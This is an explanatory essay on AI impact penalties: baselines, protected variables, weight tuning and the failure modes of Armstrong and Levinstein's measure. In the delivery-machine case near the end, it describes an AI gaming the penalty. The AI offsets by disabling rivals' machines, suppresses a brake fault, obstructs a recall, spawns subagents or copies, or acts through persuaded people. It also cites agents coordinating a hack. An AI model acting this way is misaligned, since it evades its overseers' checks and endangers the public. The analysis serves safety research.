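# Impact penalties and the choice of variables to protect: how an AI built to change little can still cause harm

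## What an impact penalty is made of

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's score. It grows with how much the system changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed it as a safeguard for systems whose goals may contain mistakes. It applies to any AI that picks its actions by looking for the highest score. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training pushes it towards whatever behaviour collects the most reward. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, and that rule usually covers the task and little else. An impact penalty is meant to cover the rest by lowering the score whenever the system changes something. But it can only count changes in features of the world that somebody has chosen to count, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this limitation.

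### Why penalise change at all

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with three goals that sound harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak system will probably pursue them as people intend. A very powerful one could satisfy the same wording by turning the Earth's resources over to paperclip production, shutting down the internet, or killing every cell in the patient's body. The obvious fix is to add clauses, such as "don't kill anyone" and "don't cause a death by accident", but the more the system can do, the more clauses it needs, covering harms such as imprisonment, lost happiness and lost liberty, and nobody knows what a complete list would contain.

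The problem can appear without superhuman power. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and the walls of the room. A robot whose goal leaves out a variable is in effect indifferent to it, and will cause a large disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Such a disruption is a side effect, meaning a change the AI causes that its task did not call for.

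Current AI systems cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks, which the models carried out through software tools. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the requested goal, so checking only for task completion would have missed many of these changes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, calls this combination of success and harm "harmful success" and warns that the apparent success may reassure the user.

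A penalty on change in general needs a justification, because what people mind is harm. Amodei and colleagues argue that people have arranged the world roughly to suit themselves, so an unplanned disturbance will on average make it worse. They also hope one penalty could serve many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people who disagree about whether an act was good may still agree that it was big, as Gandhi and Hitler would have about the invasion of Poland. These arguments support only a presumption against change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an AI running a chemical plant might find a free way to capture carbon dioxide, and an impact penalty would discourage it from using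 it.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) explored an early version of the idea: how a planning program could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Its examples included a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on the highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. The planner was given two kinds of condition. It could never violate a *dont-disturb* condition, even on a direct order. It could violate a *restore* condition temporarily if the condition held again by the end of the plan, and orders could override it. A person had to write every condition, and the method assumed that the agent was the only cause of change in its world. From 2012, Stuart Armstrong, later Levinstein's co-author, looked for a more general approach in a series of online posts.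 In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he asked readers to help him turn the thought "this AI made little difference" into a number that could be part of an AI's motivation. The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues then presented the problem to machine-learning researchers under the name "impact regularizer".

### The formula

In Armstrong and Levinstein's notation, the AI chooses whatever it expects to give the highest value of

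U = u − μR

The first term, u, scores how well the AI achieves its task, apart from any penalty. R measures how much the AI changes the world. The penalty weight, μ, sets how much a unit of impact counts against a unit of task success, and the product μR is the impact penalty. Later proposals mostly keep this structure but use different letters.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two tasks to explain why subtracting a penalty for impact is preferable to forbidding impact outright. A robot crossing a room can take slightly longer and go around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, yet small enough that the omelette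 is still worth making.

An AI that trades task score against penalty will accept a large penalty if the score is high enough, so Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be a bounded goal, one whose score cannot rise above a fixed maximum. Suppose u gives one point per paperclip without limit, and tearing down a city for its steel carries a penalty of a million points. If the steel yields two million paperclips, the AI scores higher by tearing down the city. Armstrong's 2012 post therefore used a goal that rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Suppose this goal is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An AI that does nothing then scores at least 0 on the task and, if doing nothing counts as no impact, receives no penalty. Any plan with a penalty μR above 1 has a total score below zero, however well it does the task, so the AI does better by staying idle. As a commenter on Armstrong's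 post pointed out, this limits the impact of whichever plan the AI picks to 1/μ. The limit applies to the AI's own estimate of impact, so the actual impact can exceed it if the forecast is bad.

The ceiling also has to be easy to reach, or the AI will need drastic means to get near it. And a ceiling does little without a penalty. An AI with its thousand paperclips could keep building better instruments to count them, because each recount makes the full score slightly more certain.

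R should have no upper limit. Otherwise, an AI that had reached the limit could wreck everything else without increasing its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show this problem in a measure based only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The first irreversible act takes the measure to its maximum, so a hundred broken vases are penalized the same as one. Strictly, μR only needs to be able to exceed the whole range of u. Armstrong and Levinstein write that R has no bound, but one of the measures they propose is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With u also ranging from 0 to 1, such a measure rules out the worst plans only if μ is greater than 1.

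### Four choices and a household robot

Nobody can compute the penalty until a designer has made four choices:

- the baseline, meaning the state of the world that serves as the comparison;
- the protected variables, which are the features whose change the penalty counts (the penalty ignores every other feature, and those are the unprotected variables);
- the distance measure, the rule that turns differences in the protected variables into one number;
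- the penalty weight μ.

Krakovna and colleagues combine the protected variables and the distance measure into a single "deviation measure". Amodei and colleagues' example of a spinning fan shows a reason to keep them separate. The room is constantly changing if its description includes the position of the blades, but unchanging if it includes only whether the fan is on. The same distance measure can therefore give opposite results depending on which variables describe the room.

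A robot has to carry a box of groceries from the hall to the kitchen while the resident eats an apple from a bowl of three. The task goal u is 1 for the fastest delivery, slightly less for a slower one, and 0 for none. The baseline is the flat as it would be a minute later if the robot had stood still. The protected variables count the intact vases, the chairs in their places and the apples in the bowl. The distance measure adds 1 for each vase that differs from the baseline and 0.1 for each chair or apple. The weight μ is 0.5, so the designer values an unbroken vase at half a delivery. The bowl holds two apples in both the baseline and every actual outcome, so the resident's snack adds nothing to R.

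| Plan | u | R | U = u − 0.5R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line, breaking a vase | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Detour, pushing a chair aside | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Along the wall, gouging the plaster | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

The robot breaks the vase when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty makes it gouge the plaster instead, because the plaster is not a protected variable and damage to it adds nothing to the penalty. If the designer adds the wall to the list and counts a gouge as 1, the wall route's score falls to 0.48 and the robot takes the detour, presumably the intended route. This result still depends on the distance measure. If the designer had counted a displaced chair as 1, the same as a vase, the detour would score 0.45 and the robot would break the vase again.

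The list here has four entries. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine billions.

### Three baselines

Most of the literature works with three baselines, which the robot's errand can illustrate.

A **starting-state** baseline compares the world with how it was when the AI began. Every later change counts, whoever caused it, so the resident's apple adds 0.1 to R even if the robot never moves.

The **inaction from the start** baseline compares the actual world with the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted. The table uses this baseline, which doesn't count the eaten apple as a change because the resident would have eaten it anyway.

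A **stepwise inaction** baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action. If a robot pushes a chair out of place, the penalty counts the change when the robot makes it, and from the next step on, the chair's new position is part of the baseline.

A baseline here is a reference point for measuring change; *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from the kind of baseline that sets a standard for how well an AI should perform. It need not describe a good or safe world, but it does need a careful definition of "doing nothing". Amodei and colleagues observe that if a robot is halfway across a room with a heavy box, suddenly stopping may be far from passive. Krakovna and colleagues give their agent a special action with the same effect as being off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a world in which the AI was never successfully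 switched on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagine the start signal passing through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its forecast of the world given that the signal arrived with its forecast given that it did not.

Stepwise inaction by itself misses delayed effects. If a robot sets a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole when the penalty for that action is computed, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the AI idle in both. Each of the three baselines also creates its own bad incentives, such as an incentive to stop the resident from eating the apple.

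### Setting the weight

The penalty weight, μ, seems the easiest of the four choices because it can be adjusted until the AI behaves as intended. If μ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the AI does nothing. The second failure can be complete. When *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with a penalty for rule violations and no reward for results, task success fell to zero in every run. The natural procedure is to start with μ large enough to keep the AI idle, then lower it until the AI begins to do something useful.

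With the wall now on the list, this works for the robot. The detour scores better than breaking the vase when μ is above about 0.056, and better than standing still when μ is below 9.5. The top of that range is about 170 times the bottom, so a designer could easily choose a value that works.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the useful range of weights would be so wide for a powerful AI. People might report and discuss the mere fact that it had done anything, which could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Every plan except idleness would then carry a large fixed penalty. Suppose that any movement by the robot adds 10 to R, because the resident notices, phones a friend and leaves late for work. The useful range shrinks to between 0.056 and 0.094. A designer who starts at 0.8 and keeps halving the weight will see an idle robot at 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and a broken vase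 at 0.05. Lindner and colleagues make the general point that, for a fixed step size, the tuning may always jump from a weight that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a million uneventful steps before the one that lands in the dangerous zone.

Smaller steps would solve the problem in that case, but not if the fixed part of the impact is 20. No useful range of μ then exists, and as the designer lowers μ, the robot first acts at about 0.048, by breaking the vase. In general, a useful range exists only if the careful plan achieves more of the task per unit of impact than the dangerous plan does. A large fixed part favours the dangerous plan, which spreads it over a higher task score. A hard limit would do better here, since requiring R to stay below 20.5 selects the detour. But the designer would have to know that number in advance, and designers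 adjust μ because they don't know the right number.

The designer also has to recognise when the penalty's weight has reached the useful range. With a household robot, the designer can check whether the vase is broken. Naiff and Goel note that a more capable AI may foresee some long-term effects of an action that the people watching it cannot, so those people might think a weight is safe when it is already too low.

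## Describing the world by billions of measurements

The billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein have in mind include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables need not be ones that people worry about an AI changing. The idea is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing something, and that a long and varied list will probably include some of what it disturbs, even if nobody can say in advance which ones.

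They call the proposal "twenty billion questions". Three years earlier, in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had called it "twenty (million) questions". His list ranged from the GDP of every country to the ticket prices of travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. In that version, a "master" AI writes the program for a "disciple" AI, and the penalty compares the world in which the program arrives with the world in which a chance event erases it.

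### From measurements to cells

An AI's impact can't be measured by the obvious method of comparing the probability of every fully detailed future with the AI on and with the AI off. Each of these futures either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two forecasts. The forecasts therefore have no futures in common, and an idle AI would get the same impact score as one that conquers the galaxy.

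Coarse-graining gets around this by treating all worlds that agree on the chosen variables as the same. The designer first picks the variables and cuts the continuous ones, such as air pressure, into ranges. The values that a world w has on all these variables form a long list, the world vector V_w. Worlds with the same vector belong to the same cell. The AI then forecasts the probability of each cell twice, once given X (the start signal gets through and the AI runs) and once given ¬X (something blocks the signal). The penalty depends on the largest gap between the two forecasts:

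R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Suppose there are only two variables, whether Shanghai shares go up and the weather in Dhaka. Each has two values, and all four combinations are equally likely with the AI off, so shares have a 50% chance of going up. The AI's trading raises that chance to 70% and has no effect on the weather.

| Cell | AI off | AI on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure high, shares up | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
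| Pressure low, shares up | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Pressure high, shares down | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pressure low, shares down | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

R is 0.10, but it would have been 0.20 with the Shanghai variable alone. The Dhaka variable splits each Shanghai outcome between two cells, which halves the gap even though the AI's effect on the shares is the same. This hardly matters with two variables.

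The AI computes R from its own forecasts, so nobody has to measure variables such as air pressure. The variables serve only to sort possible worlds into groups.

### Why the list is so long and so strange

Most attempts to write safety into a goal depend on defining the important words correctly. Armstrong and Levinstein want to avoid that, so their variables can be crude. The closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. If the exchange no longer exists in some future, the wire may carry noise or nothing, but the same rule still classifies worlds with the AI and worlds without it. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong argued that iron in the upper atmosphere is far easier to define than love, because the definition needs only some physics and a notion of position.

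Critics in the same thread replied that an AI's program represents the iron only through sensor readings or the AI's own estimates, either of which the AI might corrupt. Armstrong agreed that the method probably fails if the AI lacks a decent model of the world. He had already admitted in his post that the AI could in theory take over the cosmos while GDP barely changed or, more plausibly, while the GDP readings it received barely changed.

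His answer was to add more variables and more ways of estimating each one. Each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of cells, so 300 of them give more cells than there are particles in the observable universe. An AI looking for a harmful plan that avoids the penalty has to satisfy every constraint at once, so Armstrong and Levinstein expect the search to become harder fairly quickly as the list grows. The AI also has little to gain from searching, because its bounded goal is nearly complete after a modest number of paperclips, and even a small risk of a large penalty should outweigh the remaining gain.

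The number of cells exaggerates the protection, though. Adding Io's rotation to the list multiplies the cells, but a plan confined to Earth meets that constraint automatically. The protection depends on how many of the variables a harmful plan would have to disturb, and nobody knows that number for a plan nobody has thought of. Armstrong said he wouldn't know where to begin looking for a loophole in a few million such constraints. This didn't reassure one commenter, who recalled the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that a designer can make a system so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

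Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set every variable to whatever value it liked. The list therefore has to catch the AI before it begins any sweeping change. In the comments of 2012, Armstrong suggested computing the gap at every moment and using the largest, so that seizing the world would bring the same penalty even if the AI later put all the measurements back. But as one reader noted, any useful AI will leave the world looking very different in a hundred million years, and the largest gap over all time would then be big whatever the AI did. Armstrong proposed giving later moments less weight.

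### What has to stay off the list

The AI's own electricity consumption is the clearest example of a variable that would make the method fail. It is above zero in every world where the AI runs and zero in every world where it doesn't, so no cell would be possible in both forecasts, and the original difficulty would return. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude it, but they would accept the whole county's electricity consumption, as long as ordinary fluctuations are likely to hide the AI's share.

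They also suggest sealing the AI in a box, for the unusual purpose of hiding that it is on. If nobody knows it is on, the news can't move share prices or change anyone's plans, and the remaining impact comes from the AI's decisions. This would help with the large fixed impact that can leave no useful range for the penalty weight.

The result that people want from the AI causes a similar problem. If its job is to send out a useful message, the message itself is strong evidence that the AI is on, and everything people do in response counts as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore install a second system that emits a random message whenever the AI is off, and compare only those worlds in which the same message, O, came out:

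R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The penalty then does not apply to the content of the AI's message, but it still applies to anything else the AI does, such as escaping from the box. The message can be as dangerous as before, and this is called the "unsafe output channel".

A more cautious variant covers stock-market advice. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random picker does if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, people announce it, and the penalty compares only worlds with that announcement. A random pick succeeds one time in a thousand, so the comparison is with a world in which the investors got lucky. The AI can make their success much more likely, but the resulting world has to resemble one that luck could have produced.

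### A test with a thousand coins

A calculation, which does not come from Armstrong and Levinstein, shows how the formula behaves as the list gets longer. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no variables and, with the AI off, each is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, each with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Now the AI pushes every variable to a 90% chance of "yes". Anyone who read the measurements would find about 900 yeses instead of about 500. But even the most likely cell, the one with 1,000 yeses, has a probability of only 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The forecasts differ most on this cell, by about the same amount, so R is about 10⁻⁴⁶ and the penalty is negligible at any ordinary weight.

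Assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic, but the problem also arises without it. R can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell in either forecast. A sufficiently detailed description of an uncertain world makes every cell improbable, so R stays near zero for almost anything the AI does.

R can be tiny even when the AI drastically changes a variable on the list. If the only variable is whether anyone will be alive in fifty years, and the forecast is 99% "yes" with the AI off and 0% with it on, R is 0.99, as it should be. If we add the 1,000 coins, which the AI leaves alone, R falls to about 10⁻³⁰¹, because each coin halves it. Armstrong wanted the opposite. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he explained that he treated cells as entirely distinct so that one disturbed variable would count fully, however normal the rest looked. He wrote that a guard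 who reports no intruder on any camera except the broken one has the wrong attitude.

The problem remains even with an enormous penalty weight. At μ = 10⁴⁶, the penalty for pushing all the coins to 90% is about 1.7 points, more than the AI can earn from the task if its score runs from 0 to 1. The penalty for pushing them to 89% is less than 0.0001 points, and the penalty for killing everyone is still negligible.

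Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well. A natural candidate is to add up the gaps over all the cells, as Armstrong did in 2012. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical forecasts) to 1 (no overlap). It measures how well someone who sees the measurements could guess whether the AI was on, if both cases were equally likely beforehand. At a distance of 0 they can do no better than chance, and at 1 they can always tell.

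Adding untouched coins leaves this measure unchanged, but its weakness is that many small shifts add up. If the AI moves each of the 1,000 variables from 50% to 55%, the distance is about 0.89, and the guesser is right 94% of the time. With a billion such variables, a shift of one hundredth of a percentage point in each gives a distance of 0.998. The measure is then saturated, meaning it is so close to its maximum that further harm can hardly raise it.

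Saturation is dangerous because it limits how large the weight μ can be if the AI is to act at all. Suppose that any action by the AI causes those billion tiny shifts, perhaps because people hear about it. With a task score between 0 and 1, the AI acts only if μ is no higher than about 1.002. Killing everyone can then add at most about 0.002 to its penalty, so the AI would do it to raise its task score by that much.

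A third measure compares the two forecasts for each variable separately and uses the largest gap. The table compares all three measures for the 1,000 coins.

| What the AI does | Largest gap in one cell (R) | Total variation distance | Largest gap in one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves every variable to 55% | 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁰ | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Moves every variable to 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.00 | 0.40 |
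| Fixes one at "yes", leaves 999 alone | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixes 900 at "yes", leaves 100 alone | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fixes all 1,000 at "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last column ignores how variables go together, although it looks the most sensible and would also give 0.99 for the death of everyone, with or without the coins. Suppose 1,000 towns each have an independent 10% chance of a blackout this winter. The AI connects their power grids so that there is a 10% chance that all of them fail at once and a 90% chance that none does. Each town's forecast is still 10%, so the largest gap in one variable is zero. The cells do capture the change, since the chance of no blackout anywhere rises from almost nothing to 90%, which makes R 0.9. The original formula therefore works well where the AI makes an uncertain world predictable, but badly where much uncertainty remains.

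Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a measure that avoids saturation. They imagine an ideal observer who receives randomly chosen data from a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years ahead, and ask what fraction of the data it needs before the expected odds that the AI was on, or that it was off, exceed ten to one. As printed, their R is that fraction, which is larger for a stealthier AI, so a penalty would have to use something like its inverse. With the coins, the observer needs about 230 readings if the AI has moved them all to 55% and only five if it has moved them to 90%, a difference that barely shows in total variation distance. But this measures only how many traces the AI leaves. If everyone's death showed up in only one extra reading, the observer would need about 90 readings, so killing everyone would count as less impact than moving a thousand coins to 90%.

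*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Armstrong and Levinstein's work among earlier impact measures but builds instead on a penalty for changes in what the AI could achieve. It adjusts the penalty's weight during use rather than fixing it beforehand.

### Chaotic effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and an early critic of the proposal, described a form of saturation that comes from physics. The simplest penalty counts the variables that an action causally affects. Twitching a thumb changes the gravitational pull on atoms at the other side of the galaxy by a tiny amount. Every action therefore affects every variable and receives the same maximum penalty, so the penalty has no influence on which action the AI picks. This failure might appear only after testing, because an AI with a crude picture of the world would believe that most of its actions affect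 only a few things and would behave carefully. The penalty would stop working once the AI learned enough physics to see that its actions affect everything.

Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only differences the AI can predict should count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. The consequence is large, but many small things could have swung such an election. Judged beforehand, the breakfast made Alice no more likely to win, so the penalty should be close to zero.

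To get this result, the AI has to estimate the probability of a cell with itself switched on, then with itself switched off, and only then subtract, as *The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies. Suppose it instead estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, and knew that its activity would move a hurricane but not where. The expected difference would be large, although the forecast for any particular place would be the same in both cases.

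Naiff and Goel use the riskier order when they restate the proposal in the language of reinforcement learning. They suggest, for example, measuring impact as the expected size of the largest gap between the actual variables and the baseline ones. If the 1,000 coins fall independently in the two worlds, at least one is almost certain to differ, so the measure is at its maximum even for an AI that does nothing. Their formula avoids this problem only if the AI forecasts both worlds with the same chance events.

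Yudkowsky argued in the comments on the 2012 post that chaos spreads any disturbance, even the switching of the AI's own transistors. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered with a model of a hurricane that occurs if an odd number of a million coin tosses come up heads. Turning over any one coin reverses the outcome. But as long as at least one other coin is fair and nobody has seen it, the probability of a hurricane is 50% before and after. The penalty compares probabilities in the AI's own forecast, so the switching of its transistors adds almost nothing to it.

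This seems right for hurricanes but is less convincing for effects that a very intelligent system could trace. Another commenter gave an example in which researchers ask an AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI sees that "yes" would prove a theorem, that the theorem would make possible some new applied physics, and that the physics would lead to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would also give the researchers information. Yudkowsky thought that a single such foreseeable chain was enough to revive his objection, because the AI would then have a reason to intervene on a huge scale to cancel the effect.

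Armstrong expected such an AI to do nothing, since doing nothing carries no penalty. An AI that does nothing is useless, though safe if its designers have defined "nothing" well. He therefore wanted variables that are too chaotic for the AI to predict after a small disturbance but that it can predict after a large one. For instance, an AI might be able to predict how its first successful test will move the Dow Jones average, but perhaps not how the test will affect the average's volatility. He called the full set of requirements "a tall order".

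This is even harder with the 2015 formula. Variables that stay chaotic whatever the AI does act like the coins in the earlier test, and each one pushes R closer to zero. A hundred fair coins would divide it by about 10³⁰. Such variables would spare the AI a penalty for harmless actions, but also for harmful ones.

Counting only predictable differences also makes the penalty depend on what the AI knows. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as partly an advantage, because an AI's ignorance helps to separate its accidental effects from its deliberate ones. Yudkowsky asked whether it would then be acceptable to release a poison as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill a thousand people in a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so a measure that takes the residents one at a time and uses the largest difference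 registers almost nothing. The total number of deaths is perfectly predictable, and the same measure registers it clearly if that total is on the list of measurements.

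## A worked case: protecting the number of deployed AI-controlled systems

A natural way to register many small changes at once is to add a total to the list of protected variables, and designers might well want to protect the number of machines under AI control. An AI can often get around a restriction by creating a subagent, a separate system that acts on its behalf. Armstrong's 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard* gives the example of an AI that may use only a certain number of computer cycles. If it can build a second AI within that limit, the second AI can use any number of cycles. Switching off the first AI then achieves little, because its subagents keep running. Even an AI whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents.

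A penalty on any change in the number of AI-controlled systems looks like a direct answer. No published work seems to go through this case in detail, so the example below and all its numbers are invented.

### Ten thousand delivery machines

A country has 10,000 AI-controlled delivery machines, mostly vans and drones. One large company operates 2,000 of them and 40 small companies operate 200 each. The large company builds a new AI to speed up its deliveries, with a task goal u that runs from 0 to 1. The number of machines is the only protected variable. R is the change in that number, in thousands, and the weight μ is 0.5. Deploying 2,000 extra machines therefore lowers the AI's score by one point, which is the most it can gain from the task.

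The new AI is itself an AI-controlled system, so the designers should leave it out of the count. Including it would hardly matter with this penalty, because one extra system adds only 0.0005 points. With Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, including it could be as serious as putting the AI's own electricity consumption on the list, because if the count were otherwise certain, it would reveal whether the AI is on.

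The baseline is inaction from the start, and without the AI the number would stay at 10,000. These four outcomes also leave it at 10,000, so the AI pays no penalty for any of them:

- The AI replaces every machine with one that has 100 times the computing power.
- The small companies hand all their machines over to the large one.
- The AI deploys 2,000 new machines for the large company and disables 50 belonging to each of the small ones.
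- The AI gives the small companies' machines new instructions, so that they pull over for the large company's vans even when they are carrying urgent medicine.

The designers could respond by protecting more variables. The table shows three candidates, with computing power in units of one present-day machine. A bold figure differs from the baseline, so a penalty on that variable would apply to the outcome.

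| Outcome | Machines | Total computing power | Operators | Largest change in one operator's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 | 10,000 | 41 | 0 |
| More powerful machines | 10,000 | **1,000,000** | 41 | 0 |
| A single operator | 10,000 | 10,000 | **1** | **8,000** |
| 2,000 added, 2,000 disabled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 41 | **2,000** |
| New instructions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 41 | 0 |

Any change in the number of operators also shows up in the count per operator, so the designers need only the count per operator. But that count depends on how they define "operator". If the 40 small companies keep their names and licences while the large company makes all their decisions, a count based on licences will not change.

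Computing power is a rough measure of capability, because better software can make a machine far more capable on the same chips. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a closer measure. It grades AI agents by their causal impact, from those that can only observe their surroundings to those that approach full control of them. It also discusses "empowerment", a number between 0 and 1 for an agent's theoretical ability to influence its environment. The total of this number over all the machines might reflect better software as well as better chips. But the total measures what the machines are able to do, which stays the same when a van starts pulling over for other vans.

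New instructions therefore pass every test in the table and probably this one too. The machines could also start working together without their number changing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a hack through a shared message board.

The penalty can also make the AI's behaviour worse. Without the penalty, the AI could score 1 just by deploying 2,000 more machines. The penalty reduces that plan's score to 0, but the AI can bring it back to 1 by also disabling 2,000 of the small companies' machines. This is called offsetting, where the AI counterbalances one change with another so that the protected variable returns to its baseline value.

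### A recall of faulty machines

Suppose the operators find that 3,000 machines have faulty brakes and decide to recall them, which would reduce the number deployed to 7,000. Whether the AI has a reason to obstruct the recall depends on the baseline. The table assumes that the AI completes its task either way, so u is 1.

| Baseline | Number in baseline | U if the AI allows the recall | U if the AI prevents it |
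|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10,000 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Inaction from the start | 7,000 | 1 | −0.5 |

With a starting-state baseline, the AI loses 1.5 points if the recall goes ahead, more than its whole task is worth. It could avoid the penalty by losing the recall notices or by persuading the operators that the brakes are fine. It could also let the recall go ahead and deploy 3,000 new machines of its own, which would bring the number back to 10,000 and more than double the large company's fleet. Each of these actions would be interference, because it would prevent a change that people would have made anyway. Naiff and Goel set the starting-state baseline aside for this reason.

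With an inaction baseline, the AI has no reason to interfere, because the operators would have recalled the machines without it. But suppose the AI discovers the fault and nobody else would have noticed. In the baseline, all 10,000 machines then stay deployed. If the AI reports the fault, the operators recall 3,000 machines and the AI loses 1.5 points, whereas it loses none by saying nothing. A stepwise baseline would not help, because the AI would compare a forecast in which it has just reported the fault with one in which it has not.

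The designers could penalise only increases, since they mainly fear that the AI will multiply machines. The AI could then report the fault without a penalty, but it could also disable any number of the other companies' machines without a penalty and without replacing them. If the designers combined this rule with a starting-state baseline, every recall would also make room for new machines. After the number had fallen to 7,000, the AI could deploy 3,000 before the penalty began.

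### What counts as one system

The example has so far assumed that the machines are easy to count. This is reasonable for vans and drones with one control program each, but an AI trying to expand could do so in ways that are harder to count.

Suppose the large company runs all 2,000 of its vans from a single program in a data centre, while each of the other 8,000 vehicles carries its own program. Counting vehicles gives 10,000 systems, and counting programs gives 8,001. If the penalty counts programs, the AI can connect another 5,000 vans to the data centre program without changing the total. If the penalty counts vehicles, the AI can start any number of programs that have no vehicle, such as programs that trade shares or break into computers, and the total still won't change.

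Copies cause a similar difficulty, since copying an AI is about as easy as copying any other large file. If every stored copy counts, a routine backup changes the number. If only running copies count, the AI can store a million copies around the world and the number will stay at 10,000 until they start running.

The AI may not need machines. It could advise the small companies' dispatchers, who may come to follow its advice without thinking if it is good enough. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI can persuade a human to act for it instead of creating a subagent. A commenter on the post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that if a penalty leaves out people's reactions to an AI, the AI has an incentive to act through people. But counting everyone who takes an AI's advice as an AI-controlled system would include every driver who follows a navigation app.

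In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong found it almost impossible to define a subagent. He asked whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be an artwork or a slow computer. A sufficiently catchy idea might turn the whole human population into subagents.

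The best definition Armstrong had found was that subagents are intelligences that can plan and react. A meteor heading for Earth should have a large effect on the future, but a capable subagent would probably deflect it. One could therefore test for subagents by looking for things that would keep such an event from having much effect. But an AI that knew the test could build subagents that do not react in the way the test looks for. Armstrong also imagined an alien agent on the meteor that will take over the solar system only if it finds no subagent on Earth. The meteor's arrival then has a large effect only when there is no subagent, but this difference does not depend on anyone's ability to react.

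A more precise definition exists, but it does not help with counting. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Their post of the same name uses a thermostat as an example. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

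The same reasoning applies to AI systems that stop learning once training ends. The training process is an agent under this definition, but the finished program generally is not. If all 10,000 delivery machines run finished programs from one manufacturer, there may be one agent at the factory and none on the road. Deploying another 10,000 machines would not change either number. Designers who want to count machines therefore need a different definition, though this is no objection to the one Kenton and colleagues devised for analysing the safety of machine-learning systems with causal models.

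Armstrong's alternative was to look for powerful agents rather than agents in general. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, he imagines someone who wants to predict the future and knows everything about the world at the moment a superintelligent AI starts up. The AI would be the most valuable thing to know about. He therefore proposes defining the agent as whatever part of the world would be most valuable to know about or change.

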